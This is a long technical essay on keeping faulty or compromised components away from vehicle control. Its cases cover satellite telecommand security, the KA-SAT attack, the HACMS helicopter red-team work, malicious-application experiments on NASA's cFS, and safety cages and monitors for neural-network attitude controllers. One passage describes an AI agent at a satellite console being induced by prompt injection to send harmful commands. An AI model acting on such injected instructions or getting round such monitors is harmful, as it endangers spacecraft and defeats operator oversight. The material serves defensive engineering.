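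### A route that software can't block

Many satellites have a backup route that uses simple electrical pulses, which operators can use if the flight software has crashed. According to CCSDS, some missions use the destination in the segment header to send ordinary commands to the flight processor and high-priority ones to a pulse generator. ESA describes a circuit design that combines the telecommand decoder and the pulse unit in one module. The circuit reads which output to activate and sends a pulse there, which can trip a switch that cuts and restores the flight processor's power. The pulse route typically uses analogue parts, which TU Delft describes as less prone to radiation effects. Some missions also have circuits that send the most important health data without the flight processor, so operators can see whether the pulse had any effect.

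The pulse route is the last remedy because the flight software can't block it, even if that software has frozen or an attacker has taken it over. That also makes it probably the most valuable target on the satellite. Healthy flight software might reject an absurd command, such as one to switch off the receiver's power during an emergency, but pulse commands bypass it. Designers can reduce the danger by keeping the list of pulse commands very short and by placing authentication ahead of both routes. In CCSDS's basic setting, the receiver verifies each command before the flight processor or the hardware decoder acts on it.

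An attacker can still block both routes from outside by jamming the operators' signal with radio noise. SDLS does not protect against this. Defenses include spreading the signal over many frequencies, using antennas that reject signals from a particular direction, and building satellites that can operate without commands for a while.

Rockets have a more independent channel than a satellite's pulse route, which usually shares a radio receiver with ordinary telecommands. Many rockets carry flight termination receivers, which let a safety officer destroy a rocket that veers towards people. These receivers have their own antennas, batteries and wiring to the explosive charges or engine shut-off. They share as little as possible with the guidance computer, because one of the failures they guard against is that computer steering the wrong way. The safety officer also answers to the launch site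 rather than to the team that wants the rocket to reach orbit.

A false termination command would destroy a healthy rocket, whereas operators can usually recover from a needless computer reset. The safety officer therefore sends one coded command to arm the system and another to fire it. On some newer rockets, an onboard unit with its own position sensors uses fixed rules to decide whether to terminate the flight. This removes the termination command that an attacker could forge, but it also means that nobody can overrule the unit in flight.

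### Satellites that obeyed anyone

For decades, satellite builders relied on secrecy and the high price of ground stations for security. By the early 2020s, working ground stations cost less than $10,000 each, and cloud companies rented them out. After long negotiations, security researchers obtained the onboard software of three small satellites and published an analysis in 2023.

ESTCube-1, Estonia's first satellite, had no authentication or encryption. During its mission, which ended in 2015, anyone with a suitable transmitter and knowledge of its command format could have controlled it. One of its commands could read any part of memory, and another could write to any part. Researchers rebuilt its flight computer with the same type of chip and used these commands to run their own program, which played a sound through a loudspeaker.

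OPS-SAT, an ESA satellite for experiments, was launched in 2019 with authentication in its software library, but its builders had left it off for one of the radios. The most dangerous commands had to be enabled by a setting first, a step similar to arming. This step could prevent accidents but not attacks, because an ordinary telecommand could change the setting without any further check. The software also did not check the length of a file name in one attitude-control command. In an emulation, researchers took over the flight computer by sending a single such command with a file name that was too long.

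The University of Stuttgart's Flying Laptop encrypted its telecommands but didn't authenticate them.

The researchers also surveyed 19 satellite professionals, who described 17 satellites. Nine of the satellites had some protection against commands from outsiders, and three had none. For the other five, the respondents didn't know or wouldn't answer. Respondents named a secret protocol as a defence as often as encryption. The survey was small and covered only Europe, and the three satellites were research craft, so these results don't establish how well large commercial or military satellites are protected.

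Builders now have less reason to leave commands unprotected. *Developing a CCSDS compliant platform* dates CCSDS's publication of SDLS to 2015, and before then each mission had to invent its own protection. ECSS now recommends SDLS but requires only that security match the mission's needs. IETF's *scsp URI and SCSP* (2026), a draft proposal for a new command protocol, describes SDLS as customary on established defence and agency missions, but states that many older, commercial and small satellites still use frames without authentication. This evidence on practice is weaker, because such drafts carry no official endorsement and anyone proposing a new protocol has a reason to stress the gaps. Outsiders have no standard way to check without sending commands to satellites they don't own.

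### Commands from the right place

Authentication would not have stopped every attack. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled many internet modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite broadband network. They attacked customers' equipment on the ground, not the computer that steers the satellite.

According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview*, the attackers entered through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device meant to admit only authorised users from the internet. From there they reached the trusted part of the network, which staff used to manage the service. They then moved to the segment that operated the network and sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to many modems at once. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' permanent memory, so the modems could no longer connect.

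"Legitimate" may not describe everything the attackers did. *Defending KA-SAT*, the DEF CON announcement of a talk by Viasat staff, mentions a malicious toolkit that analysts took apart to confirm it would cause the memory damage. The attackers apparently combined their own software with the network's normal means of control.

iTnews' *Misconfigured VPN behind destructive Viasat attack* reported that a factory update could repair the modems, but shipping new ones was faster, and the companies sent nearly 30,000 to distributors. According to Aerospace America, a fifth of the wind turbines that Enercon operated in Germany also could no longer be controlled remotely. But the division of the network did limit the damage, since the Aerospace Corporation's *Overview of KA-SAT Network Cyber Attack via the Cyber Supply Chain* places the incident within a single consumer partition.

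Curbo and Falco point out in *A Research Agenda for Space Flight Software Security* (2023) that attackers can use legitimate parts of a system, and that ordinary quality checks won't recognise this as a problem. A modem that accepts a management command is working as designed. Stronger authentication between the control system and the modems might not have helped much once the attackers could use the control system. A limit on how many modems one person could change in an hour would probably have helped more, as would a rule in the modem against overwriting the data it needs to reconnect.

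In late August 1988, less than two months after launch, the Soviet Mars probe Phobos 1 received a faulty sequence of commands from its own controllers. By the usual account, one character was missing, and the error started a routine that engineers had used for ground tests. The routine switched off the thrusters that controlled the probe's attitude. Engineers had known the routine was on board, but it was in permanent memory, and removing it would have meant replacing hardware shortly before launch. The probe drifted, its solar panels turned away from the Sun, and its batteries ran down. It didn't answer when the controllers tried to make contact on 2 September, and they never recovered it.

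SDLS would have accepted the Phobos 1 command, since it came from the right control centre. Authentication proves that the sender holds the key but doesn't check whether the command is safe, so ECSS lists authorisation as a separate measure. ECSS also has a rule against any single telecommand that can lose the mission, which addresses the Phobos 1 failure. A closed list would have helped only if someone had removed or disabled the test routine. Separate arming would probably have saved the probe, because one typing error is unlikely to produce two correct commands in the right order.

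An AI agent at the console would be an authorised sender, as the Phobos 1 controllers were. The satellite would therefore accept the agent's mistaken commands as authentic, along with any that an attacker induced it to send through prompt injection (instructions planted in material the agent reads). Only the closed list, the range limits and the arming rules would still protect the satellite, provided that the agent couldn't change them.

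## Does the separation hold when a part is compromised or faulty?

Range limits and arming rules protect a vehicle only if an attacker who already controls one of its programs can't get around them. Researchers tested this on a rebuilt Boeing helicopter and on NASA's open-source flight software. They gave an attacker control of one component and observed how far the damage could spread. On the helicopter, the damage stayed within that component, but in the NASA software, every component they examined was exposed.

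### A helicopter taken over within an hour

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. It was a test vehicle for High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017.

The helicopter already had two separate computers. The flight processor read the sensors and steered. The mission computer ran the camera and the radio link to the ground, so it was more than a payload computer.

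In 2013 DARPA had a red team of professional penetration testers attack the original version. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) reports that they broke in within an hour, through configuration and memory faults involving third-party software. They then moved easily to the flight processor, according to DARPA's *HACMS*, although Boeing's engineers had believed the system immune. The testers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018).

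Running flight control on a separate processor had not protected it, because orders from the ground passed through the mission computer and the flight processor had to accept commands from that computer. The mission computer's software was a single large program running on Linux, with nothing isolating the camera code from the code that issued those commands. An attacker who took over the mission computer could probably send any command that its software could.

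### Rebuilding the mission computer

The original mission software had 87,000 lines of code, too many to verify mathematically. The HACMS team instead moved it onto seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines that can enforce partitions like a separation kernel but is built for more general use. A program on seL4 can act on something only if it holds a capability, a kernel-protected token that names the thing and lists the permitted actions. For instance, it can't stop another program without a capability for that program.

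Klein and colleagues describe a simplified version of the work. Engineers first moved the whole Linux system, unchanged, into a virtual machine (a software imitation of a computer) running on seL4. This added no security, because everything an attacker might want was still in one virtual machine. They then split the system into several virtual machines, with the ground link in one and camera navigation in another, and moved the network connection those two shared into a separate component.

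Next the team replaced the most important parts with small programs that ran directly on seL4, without Linux. These handled communication, encryption and mission management. The team wrote them in Ivory, a programming language that rules out the memory errors behind many break-ins. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine because it wasn't worth rewriting. The team expected it to have vulnerabilities and designed the rest of the system so that these would do little harm.

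The team did less of this work on the flight processor. They rewrote some of its control software in Ivory, but its hardware required VxWorks, a commercial operating system without seL4's proofs. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight processor and the outside world. The flight processor, the most important computer for safety, therefore depended on the mission computer for protection.

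### Six weeks of attack, then a flight

The red team had the design documents, the source code and the finished programs, and attacked the rebuilt helicopter for six weeks without success. DARPA then gave the testers root access (full administrator rights) inside the camera partition, as if they had already broken the camera software. They still couldn't get out of the partition or disrupt anything beyond it.

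In February 2017 the team repeated the test in the air with people on board. One attack came from an infected USB device. The helicopter records flight data on a USB drive, and on the original software a virus could spread from the recording program to the camera and make it fold itself away. The camera can help steer the helicopter by locking on to a spot on the ground and working out the coordinates to circle. McKenna (2017) reports in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* that without the camera the crew would have to abandon the mission. On the rebuilt helicopter the virus never left the recording partition.

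The other attack used malicious code in the camera software, of the kind a compromised supplier might deliver. The code was meant to reroute the helicopter into airspace that the testers had declared off limits. This attack also failed, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the aircraft flew.

The six weeks of testing on the ground are better evidence of security than the flight, because the testers were free to look for any weakness, whereas in the flight they repeated particular attacks. The flight mainly showed that the new software could withstand those attacks and still fly the aircraft normally.

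The red team wrote in its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, that the vehicles were "resilient against most forms of attack to a degree rarely seen" even in hardened systems. These accounts all come from people who funded or built the technology, and a better team might succeed in a year where this one failed in six weeks. But the difference is large, since the same programme's testers had needed less than an hour to succeed before the redesign.

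### What was proved and what was only tested

DARPA writes that the testers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in the camera partition. The guarantee rests on proofs about seL4, which a computer has checked line by line. Two of them can be written in one line each, where ⊆ means "is contained in":

authority a component ever acquires ⊆ authority the policy gives it

data a component can change ⊆ data the policy lets it change

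The policy lists the permitted connections. If it contains no path from the camera partition to the flight commands, no sequence of actions by the camera software can create one. A third proof covers secrecy by establishing a form of noninterference that allows influence only along permitted paths.

The helicopter's safety depended on more than the kernel, however, and the support for the other steps varied:

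| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| The kernel's code does what its specification describes | Machine-checked proof |
| A kernel that meets the specification keeps partitions apart | Machine-checked proof, except for timing |
| The start-up program creates the partitions in the design | Proof about a precise model of the program, not its code |
| The code that carries messages between partitions is correct | Proof for one kind of message |
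| The new mission software has no memory errors | The Ivory language rules them out |
| The new mission software makes the right decisions | Mathematical checks on models of some parts, plus testing |
| The flight processor's operating system works | No proof |
| Together, these steps keep attackers away from flight control | Informal reasoning and the red team's attacks |

Different ground stations may hold different levels of control over the same aircraft, so that one can point the camera while another sets the route. Cofer and colleagues used an automated model-checking tool to verify some important rules, including that the design ignores a message from a station whose level is too low.

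In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher lists several system-wide properties that HACMS researchers proved, including protection against malformed or unauthenticated messages. But Klein and colleagues write that the link between the kernel's proofs and the security analysis of the whole system remained informal, and their account is probably safer to rely on.

Proofs also depend on assumptions about the hardware. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) lists the gaps that remained: the kernel's start-up was unverified, and the proofs used only an abstract model of the caches and the memory management unit. If the real hardware behaved differently from the model, isolation could fail even though the proofs were correct. In 2018 the complete set of proofs was current for only one of the several processor families the kernel ran on. Proofcraft, a company that maintains the proofs, has since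 extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm chips, according to the programme of the seL4 Summit (2026).

The largest exclusion was deliberate. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, because a military operator might have a reason to. They write that there is no straightforward remedy if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity. One property on Fisher's list was that the vehicle would act on every authenticated message it received. This guarantee protects the rightful operator, but the vehicle would also obey an attacker who had stolen the operator's keys.

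### Autonomy software on the same kernel

Collins Aerospace, whose predecessor led the HACMS work on aircraft, has since run a more ambitious program, RapidEdge, on seL4. RapidEdge takes a goal from an operator, divides the work among several drones and produces guidance commands for each, such as airspeed and bank angle. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, reports that it ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a surveillance mission, using a real computer board and simulated aircraft. Two of the RapidEdge applications ran outside seL4 because they didn't fit on one processor core and the kernel's support for several cores was still in development.

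This is the first step of the Little Bird retrofit, and it adds no security until engineers divide the software further. Cofer does see some benefit already, because an attacker could enter the virtual machine through only one interface. The company lists firewalls, a separate partition for trying out new functions and a monitor for the software's behaviour among the next steps. The monitor is needed because the guidance commands have to leave the partition, and the kernel can't check their content.

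### One bad component in NASA's flight software

NASA's core Flight System (cFS) is a framework for building a spacecraft's software out of separate applications, such as one for the camera and one for the reaction wheels. More than 40 NASA missions have used it. The applications share services and exchange messages over a "software bus", which delivers each message to the applications that subscribe to that type.

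All cFS applications run in a single address space, so there is no space partitioning to stop one from writing to another's memory.

Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Without Boundaries*, examined what a malicious application could do in such a system. They assumed the malicious code had already got in, for example through an infected software library, a bad update or an insider. They asked five questions about the architecture, then wrote a hostile application to test the answers in NOS3, NASA's spacecraft simulator. The application used only the functions cFS offers to every application and exploited no bugs.

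| Question | Answer for cFS | Effect in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Execution: where does a component run, and with what privileges? | In shared memory, with access to functions that stop or restart others | It deleted, restarted and reloaded an unrelated application |
| Identity: can others tell which component acted? | Each has a number, but messages don't carry a verified one | It sent a report to the ground in another application's name |
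| Communication: does anything check who may send what? | Any application can send any well-formed message | It changed the state of a device that wasn't its own |
| Observability: do reliable records exist? | Applications can suppress or erase log entries | The records didn't reliably show which application had commanded a device |
| Persistence: does a restart remove the problem? | Start-up lists and saved data reload without verification | Its altered behaviour resumed after a processor reset |

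All five experiments worked. The last two are perhaps the most worrying for operators, who rely mainly on reading the health reports and restarting the computer. In this configuration, the reports may name the wrong application, and a restart may bring the hostile one back.

The results also show a limit of telecommand authentication. cFS has an encryption component that can check commands arriving by radio, but it doesn't protect commands once they are on the software bus. A wheel application can't distinguish a command that came from the ground with a valid code from one that the camera application forged.

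### Which components and missions this covers

Vanlyssel and colleagues found that each of the 18 working components in the standard NOS3 configuration was exposed to at least one of the five attacks. These components include the reaction wheels, the star tracker, the thrusters, attitude control and the encryption component itself. Some attacks did not apply to some components, for example because the component has no device to command. The researchers attribute these gaps to what each component does, not to any security boundary.

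One of the 18 is OnAIR, NASA's platform for running artificial intelligence on board. Nothing in the study suggests that OnAIR is more dangerous than the others or that its models misbehaved. A neural network can't restart the attitude software just by outputting a wrong label, but in this configuration the ordinary program around it, with its libraries and update files, has as much authority to do so as any other application. An engineer who adds an AI component to a cFS spacecraft therefore has to restrict it by some other means.

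Vanlyssel and colleagues also compared four other open-source frameworks, none of which had authenticated identities for components, mandatory permission checks or protected logs. KubOS and ESA's NanoSat MO Framework did better on isolation because they run each application as a separate process. This lets the operating system keep the applications' memories apart, although how strictly it confines each application depends on the mission. NASA's F Prime and the European CORDET-C2 typically run their components together, as cFS does.

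The comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because it relies on documentation and selected source code. The experiments cover only one default configuration, in a simulator that doesn't reproduce every hardware protection on a real spacecraft. A mission may have unpublished controls or run its payload software on a different computer. The study shows what the framework permits by default but doesn't measure how many satellites in orbit are vulnerable.

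### Why a better kernel isn't enough

The two tests had opposite results mainly because the seL4 kernel enforced the rules, while cFS relied on applications to follow them. On seL4, the camera software couldn't stop another program because the kernel had never given it the capability. In cFS, the standard interface includes a function for restarting other applications.

Furgala, Jero and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory got cFS running on seL4 to eliminate weaknesses in the underlying operating system. The work took more than a year and required a large set of operating-system services that seL4 doesn't provide. If all the applications still share one partition, though, the five experiments should work as before, because none of them attacks the operating system and the kernel would protect only the boundary around the whole group.

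The gain comes from dividing the applications. A Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) project runs cFS on seL4 in smaller, isolated segments, each with only the access it needs. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force Research Laboratory have also written a new platform on seL4 that takes its functions from cFS. According to the seL4 Summit programme, DornerWorks is adding a virtual machine for old flight software, so that a mission can move its applications out one at a time and have a working satellite at every stage. Engineers rebuilt Little Bird in a similar order.

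Even then, each application has to send data to the others. On the rebuilt Little Bird, the worst that an attacker in the camera partition could still do was send false data to the mission manager, the program that decides where to go. The mission manager checked that data before using it, but no proof about the kernel can show that such a check is good enough. An inadequate check contributed to an accident over the Indian Ocean in which no attacker was involved.

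### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The captain pulled back on the control stick at once, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds. A weaker drop followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

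The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the cause to wrong data from a source that appeared to be working normally. The aircraft had three units that measured its motion and the air around it, including the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing loses lift, so the flight control computers lower the nose to prevent that.

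Two minutes before the first drop, one unit began sending brief false readings, or spikes. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) concludes that the unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. For instance, it could send an altitude labelled as an angle of attack. The unit marked these air readings as valid, and its self-tests weren't designed to detect that kind of error.

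The flight control computers compared all three angle-of-attack readings and, if the readings agreed, used the average of the first two. If the first or second differed too much from the others, the computers ignored new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled single spikes well, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through as the computers returned to live data. If the true angle was 2 degrees and the false reading was 50, the average would be 26, far more than a wing can normally sustain, and the computers would push the nose down.

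No partition failed in this accident. The three units were separate, and the two without the fault worked normally throughout. The false readings arrived on the right connection, in the right format, from a unit authorized to send them. Having several flight control computers didn't help, because they all used the same rule.

The designers had not been careless, but reviews, simulations and a formal safety assessment in the early 1990s all missed the flaw. It caused a nose-down command only once in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate the certification rules allowed for an event of this severity. The ATSB (2011) records that Airbus has since redesigned the calculation so that wrong data from any one unit can't affect it. The fix improved how the data is judged because there was no boundary to repair.

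### A lost picture on Mars

In 2021, NASA's 1.8-kilogram helicopter Ingenuity became the first aircraft to fly on another planet. It needed a fast processor to navigate by camera and a dependable one to stay upright. No single processor light enough to carry was both, so its designers used separate ones. Grip, Lam and colleagues describe the design in *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*.

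The navigation computer had a Snapdragon 801, a mobile-phone processor, and ran Linux. It compared 30 pictures of the ground each second to estimate the helicopter's position and speed. It was powerful, but neither it nor its data link was guaranteed to deliver data on time.

The flight processor was a much simpler chip with two cores that ran the same instructions in step. If radiation made their results differ, a separate radiation-tolerant chip, which also routed data between the parts, switched control to an identical spare processor. The flight processor adjusted the rotor blades 500 times a second. It took position estimates from the navigation computer but updated them itself, using its own motion-sensor feed.

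This design included a fallback in case the navigation computer went silent. For a short gap, the flight processor carried on from the last estimate. If 50 messages in a row failed to arrive (a tenth of a second at 500 messages a second), it switched to a cruder estimate from the motion sensors and a laser altimeter, and tried to land at once.

About 54 seconds into Ingenuity's sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, one picture was lost on its way from the camera. That loss alone would hardly have mattered, but every later picture then had the wrong timestamp, according to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. If the error was one frame, or a thirtieth of a second, a helicopter moving at 4 metres per second would have travelled 13 centimetres in that time. The navigation computer kept producing output, but its software treated such differences as errors in its own estimate and repeatedly "corrected"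 them. Ingenuity began to swing back and forth, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees.

It flew on like this to its intended landing area, so the emergency landing evidently never started. The navigation computer counted as dead only if its messages stopped, and they kept arriving.

Ingenuity landed safely, within about five metres of its target, for two main reasons. Its designers had given the control software a wide stability margin, so it could tolerate large errors, including timing errors. They had also designed the helicopter to stop using the camera in the last part of the descent, to keep its motion estimate smooth near the ground. Once it did, the swinging stopped and it levelled out. Neither measure was aimed at this particular fault, which is partly why they are worth copying.

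Ingenuity's safeguards weren't always enough. On its final flight, in January 2024, the helicopter was over smooth sand ripples with too few visible features for its camera to track. NASA concluded that the navigation system probably misjudged the helicopter's speed. The helicopter hit a slope while moving sideways too fast, and all four rotor blades broke. Every computer may have been working as designed, but the navigation software depended on features the terrain lacked.

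### What the boundary can't judge

Separation works well against a component that tries to exceed its role, but only under two conditions. A layer beneath the applications must enforce the rules, and each partition must be small enough to contain little of value if captured. Little Bird failed the second condition before its redesign, and cFS in its default form fails both.

It doesn't save the captured component itself. The red team could presumably have ruined Little Bird's pictures from inside the camera partition, and a mission that depended on those pictures would have failed even though the helicopter was safe. Separation also can't help when a component does harm within its role, whether a faulty sensor unit sends a false angle or an attacker uses an operator's stolen keys. The receiver has to deal with these cases, and the accidents suggest which checks are useful:

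- A check that messages are arriving detects a dead sender. It would have missed both the Qantas fault and the one on Ingenuity's sixth flight.
- A range check rejects impossible values, but Ingenuity's estimates were probably plausible one by one.
- Comparison with independent sources is stronger. The A330 had two correct readings available, and its redesigned software makes better use of them.
- A receiver that can do without the data for a while can ignore a source it no longer trusts.

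The last of these is easiest when the data isn't essential, as with the example satellite's image model. Ingenuity's flight processor could operate without its navigation computer only for the few seconds it took to land.

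## Where does the learned part sit on vehicles that already fly with one?

Engineers wrote the navigation software that made Ingenuity swing, but more recently neural networks have steered satellites and fighter jets, and a language model has planned two drives on Mars. Their builders put the learned part on the payload computer, in the attitude control processor, behind an aircraft's existing flight controls, or on the ground. This placement largely determines what a wrong output has to pass through before the vehicle moves.

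### On the payload computer

Most neural networks in orbit only process data, as Φsat-2's cloud model does. Engineers from Caltech and The Aerospace Corporation also used one to point a small satellite about 500 kilometres up. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained the network on board, on a payload called Edge Node Lite, to find the Moon in thermal camera images, then used its output to point the satellite at the Moon.

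To train the network, the team sent up labels for 40 pictures that the satellite had already taken, showing which pixels belonged to the Moon. The labels took up 172 kilobytes, whereas a finished network would have taken up 6.5 megabytes. Training lasted about 13 minutes, and the network scored above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means its outlines match the labels exactly. One drawback of training in orbit is that the network steering the satellite is no longer quite the one engineers tested before launch.

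The network's output reaches the wheels in five steps:

1. The payload's main computer, an NVIDIA Jetson with a graphics processor, runs the network on each picture and finds the centre of the Moon's outline.
2. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements over time, estimates the Moon's position and motion in the picture.
3. Payload software turns the estimate into a requested attitude.
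4. The payload's microcontroller, a simpler radiation-tolerant processor that links the Jetson to the rest of the satellite, passes the request to the attitude control board.
5. The board commands the wheels.

The Jetson therefore has no direct control of the wheels, but it can request any attitude it likes.

### Seven attempts to follow the Moon

The first attempts went badly. The errors here are averages over the first three minutes of each run.

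| Date | Gain | Mean error (pixels) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | 2 | None recorded | The code crashed |
| 10 December 2025 | 2 | 167.8 | The Kalman filter diverged |
| 6 January 2026 | 2 | 199.7 | The satellite kept overshooting |
| 9 January 2026 | 2 | 579.8 | The satellite kept overshooting |
| 10 January 2026 | 1 | 176.8 | The satellite still swung from side to side |
| 26 January 2026 | ½ | 7.4 | Stable tracking |
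| 30 January 2026 | ½ | 13.5 | Stable tracking |

A filter diverges when its estimates drift further from the truth over time. The software multiplies the measured error by the gain to set the size of each requested turn, and the team had mistakenly set the gain to 2. If the Moon was 10 pixels left of centre, the software requested a 20-pixel turn, which would put the Moon 10 pixels to the right.

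Old pictures made this worse. The camera software held up to four pictures in a queue, and at one picture a second the newest one processed could be several seconds out of date. A simplified calculation shows how delay and gain combine. Suppose each request relies on a picture one step old, and the satellite completes each turn within one step:

next error = present error − gain × previous error

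At every step, the swings grow by about 40 per cent with a gain of 2, stay the same size with a gain of 1, and shrink by about 30 per cent with a gain of ½. A real satellite turns more gradually, but the flights followed a similar pattern.

The team also shortened the queue to one picture and doubled the picture rate. It tried smoothing the commands over four seconds, but this was counterproductive. The shorter queue was already in place during the worst run, on 9 January, so it wasn't enough by itself.

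The figure of 579.8 comes from Lupu and colleagues' measurements of the distance, in pixels, between the centre of the picture and the point where the software was trying to aim. The corners of the picture are about 410 pixels from its centre, so for at least part of that run the software was aiming outside the picture. In some of the early runs, nothing limited the filter's output to the picture's edges. The number therefore shows how extreme the software's aiming requests became, which isn't quite the same as how far the satellite pointed from the Moon.

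Most of the faults the team identified were in ordinary software around the network. The team attributes only the small swings that remained at the end to noise in the network's outlines. Seven runs are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that engineers should protect the vehicle from the whole payload computer, not just the model on it.

### Why a bad request did little harm

The satellite's designers expected experimental software to fail and added several safeguards:

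- The flight processor controls the payload's power and usually leaves it on for less than an hour.
- The microcontroller controls the Jetson's power, so it can still report on the payload's health if the Jetson won't start.
- The flight processor's lowest-priority task has to reset a hardware watchdog every ten seconds, so a more urgent task that gets stuck and occupies the processor also triggers a restart.
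- Every power reset starts the flight processor from an unmodified, read-only copy of its software. Operators can load an updated copy, but if that fails, the next restart returns to the original.
- If the battery's voltage or temperature, or the temperature of the electronics, crosses a limit, the satellite can enter safe mode and switch its payloads off.

None of these safeguards checks whether a requested direction makes sense. Wild requests did little harm mainly because this satellite has little need to point in a particular direction. Its antennas work in almost every direction, so operators could reach it and download data whatever its attitude, and it has no engine to fire in the wrong direction. Pointing the solar panels away from the Sun for too long could still have drained the battery, but the limit on payload time and the safe mode reduced that risk.

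Some of the satellite's pictures have streaks, which the team believes appeared when the Sun crossed the camera's view during a turn. The same requests to turn could have ended the mission if the satellite had a narrow-beam antenna or a telescope that sunlight could damage. On such a satellite, the attitude control board would need its own list of forbidden directions.

The payload could also affect the satellite's power supply without sending any message. In a ground test, the Jetson lost power after about 30 seconds of training because it drew short spikes of current that the flight power system couldn't supply. An earlier test had missed the problem because its artificial workload had no such spikes, even though it used more power on average. The team fixed the problem by limiting the Jetson to 15 watts instead of 20.

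### In the attitude control processor

On InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite from the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin, a neural network directly controls the reaction wheels. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit, on 30 October 2025. An earlier project planned to have a network adjust a conventional controller's commands on ESA's OPS-SAT, but its full test of AI control ran only in simulation and on ground equipment.

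The network, also called LeLaR, runs once a second. It takes in 39 numbers, including the attitude error, the satellite's rotation, the wheel speeds and the magnetic field. Most of them come in pairs, a current value and the value from one second earlier, so the input also shows how they are changing. The network has three layers of 64 units each and outputs a torque for each of the three wheels.

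All this takes 38 milliseconds on a 40-megahertz microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of memory. A cloud model may need a graphics processor and therefore a separate computer. A controller this small can run wherever the ordinary controller does, so its designers have to decide on safety grounds alone how far to separate it.

The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the network towards those that earn a higher score. The score rewarded turning quickly to the target and then keeping still. The final stage of training covered a billion simulated seconds, or nearly 32 years. The simulator varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 per cent and added sensor noise, so that the network wouldn't depend on an exact model of the satellite.

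On the first flight, the satellite took 114 seconds to settle within one degree of its target on every axis. In December 2025 the team compared a retrained network with InnoCube's ordinary controller, which uses a written rule much like the one for the example satellite. In one test, the satellite made a first turn from whatever attitude it had, then made the same turn repeatedly. The network settled within one degree on all seven turns, and the ordinary controller did so on three. In another test, the network succeeded on all six of a set of different turns, and the ordinary controller succeeded on two. The ordinary controller needed a tolerance of two degrees to succeed every time.

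These results don't show that learned controllers are better than written rules. InnoCube's most demanding original task needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees, and its engineers hadn't tuned the ordinary controller for high performance. The network also gave more abrupt commands than the ordinary controller. Both controllers relied on a gyroscope, which measures rotation, and the reported errors were measured with the same gyroscope. The satellite had no star tracker to check those measurements for drift.

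The flights are better evidence that a network trained only in simulation can cope with real equipment. InnoCube's wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after they were switched on, and one measured wheel speed jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute. The simulator had included neither fault, yet the network kept control. The satellite took 44 to 96 seconds to settle after the repeated turn in orbit, however, compared with 36 to 38 seconds when the team simulated it.

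### The Safety Cage

Djebko and colleagues limit the network's commands with a module called the Safety Cage. It allows wheel speeds of up to 1,500 revolutions per minute on two axes and 700 on the third, and lets them change by at most 100 revolutions per minute each second. The software reduces larger commands to these limits. Limiting the wheels' speed also limits how fast they can spin the satellite.

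The cage also monitors the satellite's sensors. If the body turns faster than 20 degrees a second on any axis, or another monitored value passes its limit, the cage disables the controller. The attitude control system then sends no commands, and after a set time it switches the wheels off. An operator has to reset it before another experiment can start. The team also limited each experiment to 15 minutes.

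InnoCube can safely do nothing as a response because it has solar panels on all its long sides and gains more energy than it uses, even while tumbling. Its fallback therefore needs no working controller, unlike a safe mode that must keep the panels pointed at the Sun.

The team trained the first network without limiting the satellite's rotation, so a long turn could have triggered the cage. They retrained it with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees a second, to leave a margin. The cage never had to intervene during the experiments, which reflects well on the network but also means the flights did not test the cage's emergency response.

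The cage runs in parallel with the controller, but as a module of the same attitude control software, so it is less separated than it would be on a second processor or in a partition enforced by a kernel. The network can't tamper with the cage, but a bug in the code that loads and runs the network might corrupt the cage's memory or crash the whole program. Operators can also change the cage's limits and select a different network by telecommand, so an attacker who could forge telecommands could loosen the limits and then select a network that would misuse the extra freedom.

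### A flight with its monitors in shadow mode

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has also steered a small satellite with a neural network. AFRL (2026) announced the flight on 28 July and called it a "pivotal shift" from AI that manages sensors and payloads to AI that directly commands a spacecraft's orientation. LeLaR had done this nine months earlier. AFRL's network likewise learned by reinforcement learning, and operators uploaded it to a satellite already in orbit. According to the announcement, it steered the satellite to its objective within one orbit, without human intervention, and avoided hazardous conditions.

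The flight also tested two kinds of monitor. AFRL uses "watchdog" to mean software that detects when the network is approaching a situation nobody has verified, so that a backup can take over. "Guardrails" check the vehicle's state and the network's outputs, and intervene when either nears a set limit.

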